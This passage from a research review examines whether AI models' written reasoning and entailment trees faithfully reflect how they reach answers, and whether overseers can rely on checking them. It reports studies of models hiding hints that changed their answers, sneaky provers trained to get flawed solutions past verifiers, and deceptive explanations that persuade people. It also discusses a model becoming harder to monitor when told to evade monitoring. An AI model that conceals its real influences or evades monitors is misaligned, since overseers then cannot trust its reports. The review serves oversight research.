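C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For Gemma 3 4B and a professor's opinion, the estimate reached about 0.9 at k = 16. For the other two small models it stayed below 0.5, and for the metadata and black squares it barely rose with k.

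This shows only that a model can sometimes disclose a hint. If each response had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be about an 81% chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it, but a user who read one response would still have a 90% chance of not seeing it. The estimates are also uncertain because only 36% of the disclosures reported by the judging model were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

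The examples include both omission and fabrication. The tree about the steel handle contains nothing false, but it omits the instructor's influence on the choice of steel, which no check of the leaves and steps would reveal. The claims that the Hohokam had links to the temple-mound builders and that a man is not a tall person are false. In a tree, they would be false leaves, which a reader could find by checking the facts.

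The tree is still a good proof that steel suits the handle. But it leaves out what decided the model's choice of steel over wood, so it is an unfaithful account of that choice even if the model used every step to reach its answer.

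## How difficulty, scale and training change the picture

A model's answer may depend on its tree for some questions and not for others. A common claim is that the answer depends on the tree only when the model could not have reached it without writing out intermediate steps. If so, trees for hard questions are better evidence of how the model got its answer than trees for easy ones.

### The argument from limited computation

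A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed stack of layers. Gemma 2 9B, for example, has 42. Each layer can use the results of the one before, but a result from the last layer can't return to the first unless the model writes it down as a token. If a layer can carry out at most one round of inference, a model with L layers can't complete a proof of depth d before its first output token when:

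d > L

It would have to write down at least one intermediate conclusion and read it back, and that conclusion would then influence the answer.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this idea into a measure for comparing model architectures. Researchers at Google DeepMind first defined the measure, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that does not pass through something people can read, such as a written token.

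This limit is too loose to matter for most published trees. The BERT network whose parameters Zhang and colleagues set by hand completed a round of inference in every layer after the first. The Charlie proof needs only three rounds, and RuleTaker questions need at most five. The limit applies to a tree's depth, not its size, because a network can work on separate branches at the same time. However, a trained model usually falls well short of the limit, so only experiments can show which questions it can answer without writing out intermediate steps.

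### How far models get without writing

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* describes a test in which models must answer immediately. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Answering takes two "hops", because the model has to recall that rubidium's atomic number is 37 and then recall who won in 1937.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
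|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Progress was uneven, since Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. Gemini's scores are less certain because users can't turn off its reasoning, so the test relied on a workaround.

Models do much better when the prompt contains the facts, as it does in RuleTaker. When Opus 4.5 received a lookup table for each hop, with the tables and the question repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Matching entries in tables is easier than applying rules, but the result suggests that a recent model wouldn't need to write out the Charlie proof.

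How a model learned the facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

Text can also help when its content doesn't matter. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 in the table come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. Without this filler, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler in their older model. Filler can't carry a conclusion back to the first layer, because it is the same whatever the model has computed. But it does give the model more room to compute in parallel, and a tree could help in the same way. If removing a tree lowers accuracy, a tester should therefore also try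 replacing it with filler of the same length.

A model may follow its written steps even when it doesn't need them, as Cox and colleagues' models often did on the anachronism questions. Need is one reason for a model to use its steps, but the claim that models use them only when they need them is wrong.

### Harder questions

Jia and Mu provide the most direct evidence that difficulty matters. Gemma 2 9B followed inserted errors more often on harder sets of questions, but the researchers had also used different kinds of error on different sets. They therefore ran the missing combinations:

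| Inserted error | Easy word problems (GSM8K) | Hard multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong number or operation | 3.9% followed | 64.5% followed |
| A misleading statement | 6.5% followed | 18.6% followed |

Both kinds of error had more effect on the harder problems. Difficulty also mattered among the 29 MMLU subjects, which share one format. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of high-school psychology cases and 53.7% of global facts cases.

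The size of the effect is less certain. In a random sample, human annotators judged that Gemma had followed the error in none of the GSM8K cases, 15% of the MMLU cases and 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases. The order is the same as in the main results, but the differences are smaller. An error might also cause more wrong answers on hard questions because the model's correct answers to them are easily disrupted. Inserting a harmless paraphrase at the same point would show how often a change that adds no error also leads to a wrong answer.

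Training also appears to matter. On BIG-Bench Hard, Llama 3.1 8B followed the error in 65.5% of cases, while a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed it in 16.8%, even though the distilled model was less accurate. Jia and Mu attribute this difference to a habit of checking learned in reasoning training. They filtered the distilled model's responses differently, so the comparison is rough.

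Some studies find the opposite relationship. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports more unfaithful reasoning on both very easy and very hard problems. On LogiQA, the rate was 18.18% for easy problems and 38.25% for hard ones. The paper attributes the failures on easy problems to post-hoc rationalization and those on hard problems to skipped steps and contradictions. *Making Reasoning Matter* measures how much accuracy falls when a model receives reasoning for a different problem. For ChatGPT, the drop was 65.6 points on two-step problems and 25 points on seven-step ones. The drop can't exceed the model's original accuracy, so it may be smaller on long problems just because the model gets more of them wrong.

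In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) also found higher faithfulness scores on easier questions. They inserted steps that relabelled the answer options or introduced a mistake into the chosen one. A model counted as faithful if it followed the step and changed its conclusion, or if it explicitly rejected the step and kept its conclusion. Rejecting a mistake is easier on a question the model can already answer, so this score can rise on easy questions even if the model needs its reasoning less. Jia and Mu's results bear more directly on whether the text influences the answer.

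Even on hard questions, some steps don't matter. Li and colleagues found that the most common kind of mismatch, on both easy and hard benchmarks, was steps written after the model had apparently settled on an answer. Replacing the text of those steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 30 of the 80 correct answers on problems above a model's measured capacity came with reasoning that contained no worked enumeration.

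All of this evidence comes from chains of thought. A proof system such as All-At-Once outputs its answer before its proof tree, so the tree can't determine the answer, however difficult the question. On deeper questions, its proof accuracy fell further behind its answer accuracy.

### Larger models

In Lanham and colleagues' tests, written reasoning often changed larger models' answers less than smaller models' answers, and Boppana and colleagues found a similar trend in the DeepSeek-R1 family. On MMLU, probes accurately predicted the 671-billion-parameter model's final answer from early in its reasoning, but their accuracy started near chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gave similar results, so the trend was not smooth. The smaller models are distilled versions, so they differ from the largest in training as well as size.

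When larger models need reasoning, they are often better at using it. Xiong and colleagues tested how consistently distilled models responded to inserted steps on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.5% on average, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 57.8%. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, replacing the reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy more than ChatGPT's on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions (40.0 points against 15.3), but less on GSM8K (21.0 against 56.3). On GSM8K, GPT-4 often identified the supplied steps as wrong and continued with correct ones.

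The earlier trend therefore still holds on a fixed set of questions, where more capable models tend to need written steps less. Their trees aren't necessarily less faithful in general, because people also give them harder questions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared models with and without long reasoning on puzzles of increasing size, and long reasoning began to help only at medium complexity. As models improve, they should start to need written steps only on harder problems.

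### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding right answers. Suppose the model writes a tree T and then an answer A, and R(A) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A standard reinforcement learning update changes the model's parameters in proportion to:

(R(A) − b) × [∇ log P(T | Q) + ∇ log P(A | T, Q)]

Here b is a baseline, such as the average reward, and ∇ gives the direction of change that makes the text more probable. The expression has no term for the tree's validity. If the full proof, the shortcut tree and the gapped tree about Charlie all lead to "True", training makes each of them more likely.

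Training can still encourage good steps indirectly. If shortcut trees lead to more wrong answers over many questions, training will make them rarer. But this can happen only where the tree affects the answer, and even there training favours text that helps the model reach the right answer, which need not be valid reasoning, as Puduppully and colleagues' scrambled solutions showed.

The indirect pressure disappears when the model writes the tree after the answer. For a given answer, the reward is the same whichever tree follows, and the average of ∇ log P(T | A, Q) over trees sampled from the model is zero. So the reward does not consistently push the model towards any kind of tree, although changes to shared parameters may alter its trees as a side effect.

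Puduppully and colleagues give two examples of training that selects reasoning by its final answer. STaR (2022) keeps the reasoning that leads to correct answers and fine-tunes the model on it. Kimi K1.5's developers also judged reasoning largely by the final answer. Other developers use more complicated rewards, as Boppana and colleagues note about DeepSeek-R1.

Skywork-OR1 gives some indication of what such training does. It is the 32-billion-parameter distilled model after further reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and measured how often the final answer matched the new conclusion. On GPQA, the rate fell from 40.8% before the extra training to 29.9% after it, and on MMLU it fell from 81.8% to 49.6%. The model's responses to steps inserted earlier in the reasoning hardly changed. The drop doesn't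 prove that the training made the model's reasoning less influential, because a model that rejects the altered conclusion may be relying on the sound reasoning before it.

### Rewarding a tree's appearance

A developer could also reward trees that look clear and complete. *ReFIne* (2025) treats this as a separate goal from faithfulness. It requires interpretable reasoning to open with a roadmap, link its steps explicitly and leave out distracting content, and faithful reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer.

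A model could meet the first standard without meeting the second. A grader that saw only the text would score the full proof about Charlie above the shortcut tree, whichever one the model had used, so training on that score would teach the model to write the full proof even when it had used the shortcut. This follows from what the grader can see, but showing how often it happens would require an intervention test before and after such training.

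### FRODO: rewarding dependence

Paul and colleagues designed FRODO, the training method in *Making Reasoning Matter*, to make small models' answers depend on their written reasoning. FRODO consists of two models, the first of which writes the reasoning. For each question, GPT-3 supplied a correct chain of reasoning and incorrect ones that were either irrelevant or led to a different answer. The first model learned to prefer the correct chain through direct preference optimization, which makes preferred text more probable relative to rejected text.

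The second model reads the question x and a chain, then answers. Its training uses the correct chain r⁺ with the right answer y⁺, and a counterfactual chain r⁻ with the wrong answer y⁻ that it supports. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

- −log P(y⁺ | x, r⁺) trains the model to give the right answer after the correct chain.
- −log P(y⁻ | x, r⁻) trains it to give the wrong answer after the counterfactual chain.
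- max(0, 1 − [h(x, r⁺, y⁺) − h(x, r⁻, y⁺)]), the usual form of a margin-ranking loss, trains it to score the right answer higher after the correct chain than after the counterfactual one. Here h is the model's raw score for an answer.

Paul and colleagues compared FRODO with ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning chains, using the 3-billion-parameter version of T5:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | FRODO |
|---|---|---|
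| Accuracy, StrategyQA | 65.1% | 82.1% |
| Accuracy, QuaRel | 84.2% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy lost with a counterfactual chain, StrategyQA | 32.2 points | 39.9 points |
| Accuracy lost with a counterfactual chain, QuaRel | 29.2 points | 31.2 points |

The last two rows measure dependence on the chain, which increased clearly on StrategyQA but only slightly on QuaRel. Without the second term of the loss, the StrategyQA figure was 34.6 points, so most of the gain came from training the model to follow counterfactual chains. Because the test resembles this training, it is weak evidence that FRODO's own reasoning had more influence on its answers to ordinary questions.

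Such training can also teach a model to follow bad steps. Applied to the Charlie question, the second term would reward the answer "False" after a tree containing "Charlie is not young", even though the theory in the prompt proves that he is young. A faithful model should follow its tree in this way, but this makes the quality of the tree more important. In a manual check of 100 chains from the preference-trained model, 77% were relevant on QuaRel and 59% on OpenBookQA, up from 74% and 54% with ordinary fine-tuning. A second model that always followed these chains would often have followed irrelevant reasoning. Accuracy still rose on all four datasets, so the dependence did no net harm there.

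### Later training methods

*LIFT* also trains for dependence, by fine-tuning the model so that editing a reasoning step causes a larger drop in the original answer's probability. A model could achieve this by reacting to any strange sentence in its reasoning, so a tester would still need paraphrases as a control.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a more structural approach, one version of which prevents the answer tokens from attending to the question during each training update, so the model can learn to produce the answer only through the reasoning. The restriction does not apply when the model generates text, so the method can encourage the answer to depend on the reasoning but can't guarantee it, unlike a pipeline that always hides the question from the answerer. If the reasoning states the answer outright, the model could also satisfy the restriction by copying it.

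Other methods reward accurate reporting. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a model when its reasoning helps a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. In experiments with models of up to 235 billion parameters, this raised a monitor's accuracy by 35 percentage points when the alterations involved planted cues, but improved prediction on more general alterations by only 2 points. The gains also did not extend from cues that favor an answer to cues that count against one. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when its explanation mentions a factor if and only if that factor changed its decision.

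All four methods work on free-form text. Training for dependence could carry over to trees fairly directly, by changing an intermediate conclusion instead of a sentence. Training a model to mention its influences would also require a separate field for influences that are not premises.

### Trees written after a reasoning trace

Reasoning models often generate long reasoning and then a tidy explanation, which could be an entailment tree. Participants in the study behind *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning repetitive and poorly structured, and several could not trace its premises to its conclusions. A tree shows those links, but the model has usually reached an answer before generating it, so the tree may summarize the earlier reasoning or give a new argument for the same answer.

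Suppose the trace about Charlie says that he is big, that he is probably quiet, and then, after a check, that he is blue and therefore kind and young. The three-step tree would omit the early guess but accurately report the check. If the trace had stopped at "probably quiet", the same tree would contain two steps that appear nowhere in it. An evaluation would need at least two measures:

support = share of the tree's steps that appear in the trace

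coverage = share of the steps the answer depended on that appear in the tree

A reader can estimate support by comparing the texts. Coverage also requires tests on the trace to find out which of its steps mattered.

Xiong and colleagues studied how the final explanation relates to the trace in free text. After changing the trace's conclusion, they had six models answer either immediately or after writing an explanation. On GPQA, writing the explanation changed the answer in 29% to 51% of cases for five of the models and in 16% for QwQ-32B. In one MMLU example about a percentage of Tunisians, the trace ended with option B. QwQ answered B when it had to answer immediately, but switched to A after writing an explanation that appealed to a survey.

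A final explanation can therefore influence the answer even after a long trace, so its position alone doesn't show that it is post hoc. These rates probably overstate how often this happens in normal use, because the planted conclusions contradicted the reasoning before them and gave the models a conflict to resolve.

Explanations also omit parts of the trace that mattered. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted hints into the traces of three reasoning models, which reliably changed their answers. When asked why their answers had changed, the models failed to disclose the most extreme hints more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated reasons instead. The models had not written these hints, and the researchers asked for the explanation in a follow-up question, so a tree written straight after an ordinary trace might omit less.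 But Young found that even the text immediately following a trace often left out hints the model had mentioned in the trace.

To extend these results to trees, a researcher could change a step in the trace, have the model write a new tree, and check whether the tree changes to match. If the answer changed but the new tree kept as many of the old steps as possible, it would be a poor report of the trace. Outside researchers can run this test on open models but often not on commercial ones. For *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the researchers could collect only summaries of the reasoning of GPT-5 and two Gemini models. Comparing a tree with such a summary would show whether the two agree, but both could omit the same step.

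## Whether oversight needs trees that drive the answer

A tree that leaves out what led the model to its answer may still be enough for someone who only needs to know whether the answer is right. In oversight, a person or a weaker model judges answers they could not easily have produced themselves. Researchers disagree about whether an overseer who can check a tree also needs evidence that the answer depended on it.

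Suppose that a hospital's system recommends drug A for a patient with high blood pressure, and a pharmacist has to approve the recommendation. The system supplies this invented tree:

| Step | Children | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient has high blood pressure; drug A lowers high blood pressure | Drug A would lower the patient's blood pressure |
| 2 | Drug A would lower the patient's blood pressure; nothing in the patient's record rules out drug A; a drug that works and that nothing rules out is suitable | Drug A is suitable for the patient |

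The pharmacist can compare the leaves with the patient's record and a drug reference, then read the two steps, but she can't see why the system chose drug A.

### The case for checking the tree alone

A valid proof from true premises supports its conclusion no matter how its author found it. For example, if drug A works for this patient and nothing rules it out, it is suitable, even if the system picked it at random and wrote the tree afterwards.

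Philosophers of science similarly distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone conceives an idea, from the context of justification, in which they defend it. They often associate the terms with Hans Reichenbach's 1938 work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the view that an idea's merit doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at it had already become widespread in the nineteenth century. Philosophers still dispute where to draw the line. *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) builds on Paul Hoyningen-Huene's suggestion that the distinction is most useful for separating description from evaluation. On that reading, the pharmacist can answer the normative question of whether the facts support drug A without answering the descriptive question of how the system came to choose it.

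Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) applies a similar idea to people who make decisions with advice from AI. They argue that an explanation helps with such a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. In their main example, an AI system claims that a maze has a route to the exit and draws it. Finding a route may take a long search, but anyone can trace the drawn one to see whether it crosses a wall, regardless of how the system found it.

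To support the argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from published studies by whether the explanation allowed verification, and checked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The team did better in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the team also did better than either alone when it was shown the AI's confidence without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made the classification themselves after the results were known, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

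They conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for an isolated decision. People often solve a problem by fast intuition and then justify the solution with slower reasoning. This justification is unfaithful to how they found the solution, but it still helps a listener who can check it.

### The case for knowing why the system answered

An overseer usually wants to rely on a system for more than one answer. The model with the shortcut on the Charlie question illustrates how a valid but unfaithful proof can lead a reader to mispredict the model's answers to related questions. Fok and Weld restrict their argument to individual decisions for this reason. They accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model, audit it or predict whether its reasoning will generalize.

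Philosophers also distinguish between having a good reason and acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Two doctors may both know the facts in the pharmacist's tree and prescribe drug A, one because of those facts and the other because the manufacturer pays her. Their prescriptions for this patient are equally sound, but a hospital should trust only the first doctor with the next patient. A later version of the entry quotes Paul Moser's causal account, on which a belief is based on a reason that causally sustains it in the right way. An intervention test checks for this kind of causal connection between a tree and an answer.

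The problem is worse if a system aims to promote drug A, because it could do so without writing one invalid step. It could recommend the drug wherever a valid tree was available and leave out better options. An overseer who checked only trees would approve each recommendation and miss the pattern. Some developers therefore read a model's reasoning for signs of intent, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) describes the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, as harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor. That assessment is based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

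Francis Bacon held that his method of collecting and comparing observations both led to new knowledge and gave reason to trust it. A hospital relies on the same idea when it approves a system because the system weighs evidence properly, so the hospital needs a true account of how the system reaches its conclusions.

### Certifying an answer or a system

The disagreement largely depends on what the overseer is certifying. The pharmacist certifies an answer when she approves drug A for one patient, while the hospital certifies the system when it lets the system prescribe for patients whose trees nobody will read. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between two measures of explanations. Simulatability, described earlier, concerns the system, while verifiability is how well an explanation helps a reader judge whether a particular answer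 is correct.

The two tasks overlap when the overseer's check is fallible. Let p be the share of right answers that a given way of choosing produces. The overseer accepts a share a of the trees for right answers and a share f of the trees for wrong ones. Then:

P(answer right | tree accepted) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)f]

Suppose that the pharmacist accepts 90% of trees for right answers and 30% of trees for wrong ones. If the system chooses drugs by weighing the evidence and is right 80% of the time, an accepted answer has a 92% chance of being right. If it follows a manufacturer's leaflet and is right only 40% of the time, the chance falls to 67%, even with the same tree and the same check. These numbers are invented, but whenever the pharmacist accepts some trees for wrong answers, an accepted answer is more likely to be right if the system is right more often. If the pharmacist rejected every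 tree for a wrong answer, every accepted answer would be right, however the system chose it. The case for checking only the tree therefore depends on how well the pharmacist can reject trees for wrong answers.

### Why the check is weaker than a proof

In strict logic, adding a premise can't make a valid proof invalid, but steps in ordinary language are held to a looser standard that allows exceptions. "Drug A lowers high blood pressure" means it does so in most patients. If the pharmacist learns that a closely related drug had no effect on this patient, the first step is no longer convincing, although every leaf is still true as people normally understand it. Such exceptions also add up over a long tree.

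Further facts can overturn an ordinary inference, so it matters when a system selects only the true facts that favour its answer, as in the steel handle example. The pharmacist's tree contains nothing about drug B, which might work equally well and be safer for the kidneys. The tree still supports the claim that drug A is suitable, but the omission matters if the root is that drug A is the best choice, because the tree can't support that claim.

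Fok and Weld illustrate the same problem with a maze that has three exits. Seeing a path to one exit hardly helps someone work out which exit is closest to the start. They predict that people would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit. For the pharmacist, that means asking for a tree for each drug, including the strongest objections to drug A.

The checker can also make mistakes. Systems can produce trees for false hypotheses. The best classifier that Weir and colleagues tested on science questions accepted many inadequate steps, and people are not reliably better at judging them.

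### People and convincing explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them false, and belonged to one of five groups of 16. The groups saw different evidence, including explanations in which ChatGPT argued for its own verdict on the basis of passages from Wikipedia. The table shows how often participants were right:

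| Evidence shown | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Overall, participants were about as accurate with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were less accurate with its explanation than with no evidence. Showing them arguments for both sides removed most of this loss, but lowered their accuracy by 14 percentage points when ChatGPT was right.

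When participants rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason in their comments (41%) was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave facts that confirmed both. A tree would have made this invalid last step easy to find. A false leaf is harder to spot. When asked to support the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third for wins as a baseball manager, ChatGPT just stated that he does. The argument was consistent, so a reader could detect the error only by looking up the ranking.

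A later experiment with a stronger model made the answers hard to check independently. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 125 high-school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The reported scores imply these acceptance rates:

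| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

An argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, though the increase was larger for right answers. People again judged wrong answers most accurately when they saw arguments on both sides. With only 25 people per group, the differences on wrong answers could be due to chance. It is clearer that none of the explanations made people good at the task, since overall accuracy never rose above about 60%.

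More capable models don't seem to solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues used three language models as raters and measured how accurately they judged answers after reading the justification. They averaged this accuracy over right and wrong answers, and over answers that raters had judged correctly or incorrectly without the justification. The average tended to be lower for more accurate models, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to detect. Training on human preferences had a similar effect. Among wrong answers to grade-school word problems that one 8-billion-parameter model gave and raters missed without the justification, this training reduced the raters' accuracy from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such training makes wrong answers look more convincing.

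They also tested 19 students on competition mathematics. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference too small to mean much with so few students. Rephrasing the justifications or adding statements of confidence did not help the model raters. Comparing an answer with other attempts at the same problem did help in mathematics, and an external fact check helped on factual questions, both by adding information from outside the original justification.

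There is some evidence that readers respond to logic. In an online experiment with 1,192 participants, Danry, Pataranutaporn and Groh (2024), *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, found that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, but that participants found them less credible when they were logically invalid. This favours formats that expose each step, although a deceptive system could still use valid steps with false premises.

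### Training models to write checkable solutions

If the check is the weak point, developers can try to strengthen it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. They call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors, and they explicitly set aside how the model reasoned. The training repeats two stages:

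1. The small model, the verifier, learns to predict which solutions are correct.
2. The large model, the prover, learns to play two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The next verifier also learns from the sneaky solutions of earlier rounds, so it becomes harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues want a system to be complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts its solutions. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get an incorrect solution accepted. Neither property refers to the prover's motives. This is the most demanding form of the case for checking the tree alone, because soundness is supposed to hold even when the prover is trying to deceive.

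To test whether the solutions were also easier for people to judge, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgments. When a prover was trained only to get the right answer, the contractors judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately as training continued. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over successive rounds. By the end they were as legible as the untrained prover's, and far more of them were correct. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers, a loss they call a "legibility tax".

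The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In one solution, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and each gallon covers 400. The prover divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it concludes that they need four gallons instead of three. Every step after the division follows from its result. Contractors seemed to catch fewer sneaky solutions in later rounds, but this finding comes from a flawed pilot. Ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

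The method worked with verifiers that had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. These results are encouraging for oversight by weaker models, but Kirchner and colleagues studied only simple mathematics. The training also requires problems with known answers, and drug recommendations have no such answer key.

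They also propose letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn its reasoning into a legible justification. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tests a version in which a translator rewrites a fixed solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check. By design, the translator writes the checkable proof after the solver has settled the answer. The paper reports better legibility with no loss of accuracy, but has not yet measured the improvement with people.

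### What each test permits an overseer to conclude

An overseer can combine step checks with the tests described earlier. In the table below, a tree passes an intervention test if the answer changes to match edits to the tree but stays the same when the tree is only paraphrased. A system passes a cue test if an irrelevant cue doesn't change its answer, or if the system discloses the cue's influence. A tree passes a step check if the checker accepts every leaf and every step.

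| Test and result | What the overseer may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention test passed | The tree can influence the answer to this question | Whether the tree is valid, and why the system wrote this tree |
| Intervention test failed | This edit did not control the answer | Whether the system ignored the tree, repaired it or had another route to the answer |
| Cue test passed | This cue had no hidden effect on the questions tested | Whether other cues have one |
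| Cue test failed | Something absent from the explanation moved the answer | Whether the answer is wrong, and whether the cue worked through the tree |
| Step check passed | The stated facts support the answer, as far as the checker is reliable | How the system chose the answer, and whether omitted facts would change it |
| Step check failed | This tree does not establish the answer | Whether the answer is wrong, and whether the system used the tree |

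The last row corresponds to what Fok and Weld call one-sided verifiability. For example, if a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, the maze may still have an exit.

Suppose the pharmacist finds both steps of the drug A tree sound and all the leaves true. She then asks for a tree for drug B and looks up both drugs' effects on the kidneys herself, so that the system does not choose the source. If drug A still looks at least as good, she can approve it for this patient, whatever led the system to recommend it.

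The hospital runs a cue test before deciding whether the system may prescribe without review. It reruns 200 past cases without a manufacturer's leaflet that had been among the system's documents. In this invented example, recommendations for drug A fall from 70% to 45%, and none of the trees mentions the leaflet. The hospital can conclude that the leaflet influenced many recommendations and that the trees did not reveal it. But the leaflet may contain accurate trial results, so to find out whether the influence was improper or those patients received the wrong drug, the hospital would have to review the cases in which the recommendation changed.

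The hospital also runs an intervention test, changing the safety premise from "nothing in the patient's record rules out drug A" to "the patient's record rules out drug A". If the system then withdraws its recommendation, the premise has some effect on the answer. If the system keeps its recommendation, that doesn't yet show the tree is a rationalization, because the system may have reread the record and corrected the edit.

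Given these results, the hospital could reasonably use the system to make recommendations that a pharmacist reviews, but not to prescribe unsupervised. Removing the leaflet would eliminate one known influence on its recommendations. The hospital could also switch to a system that computes its recommendation only from the drug comparisons it displays, but it would still have to test how that system selects the facts to compare.
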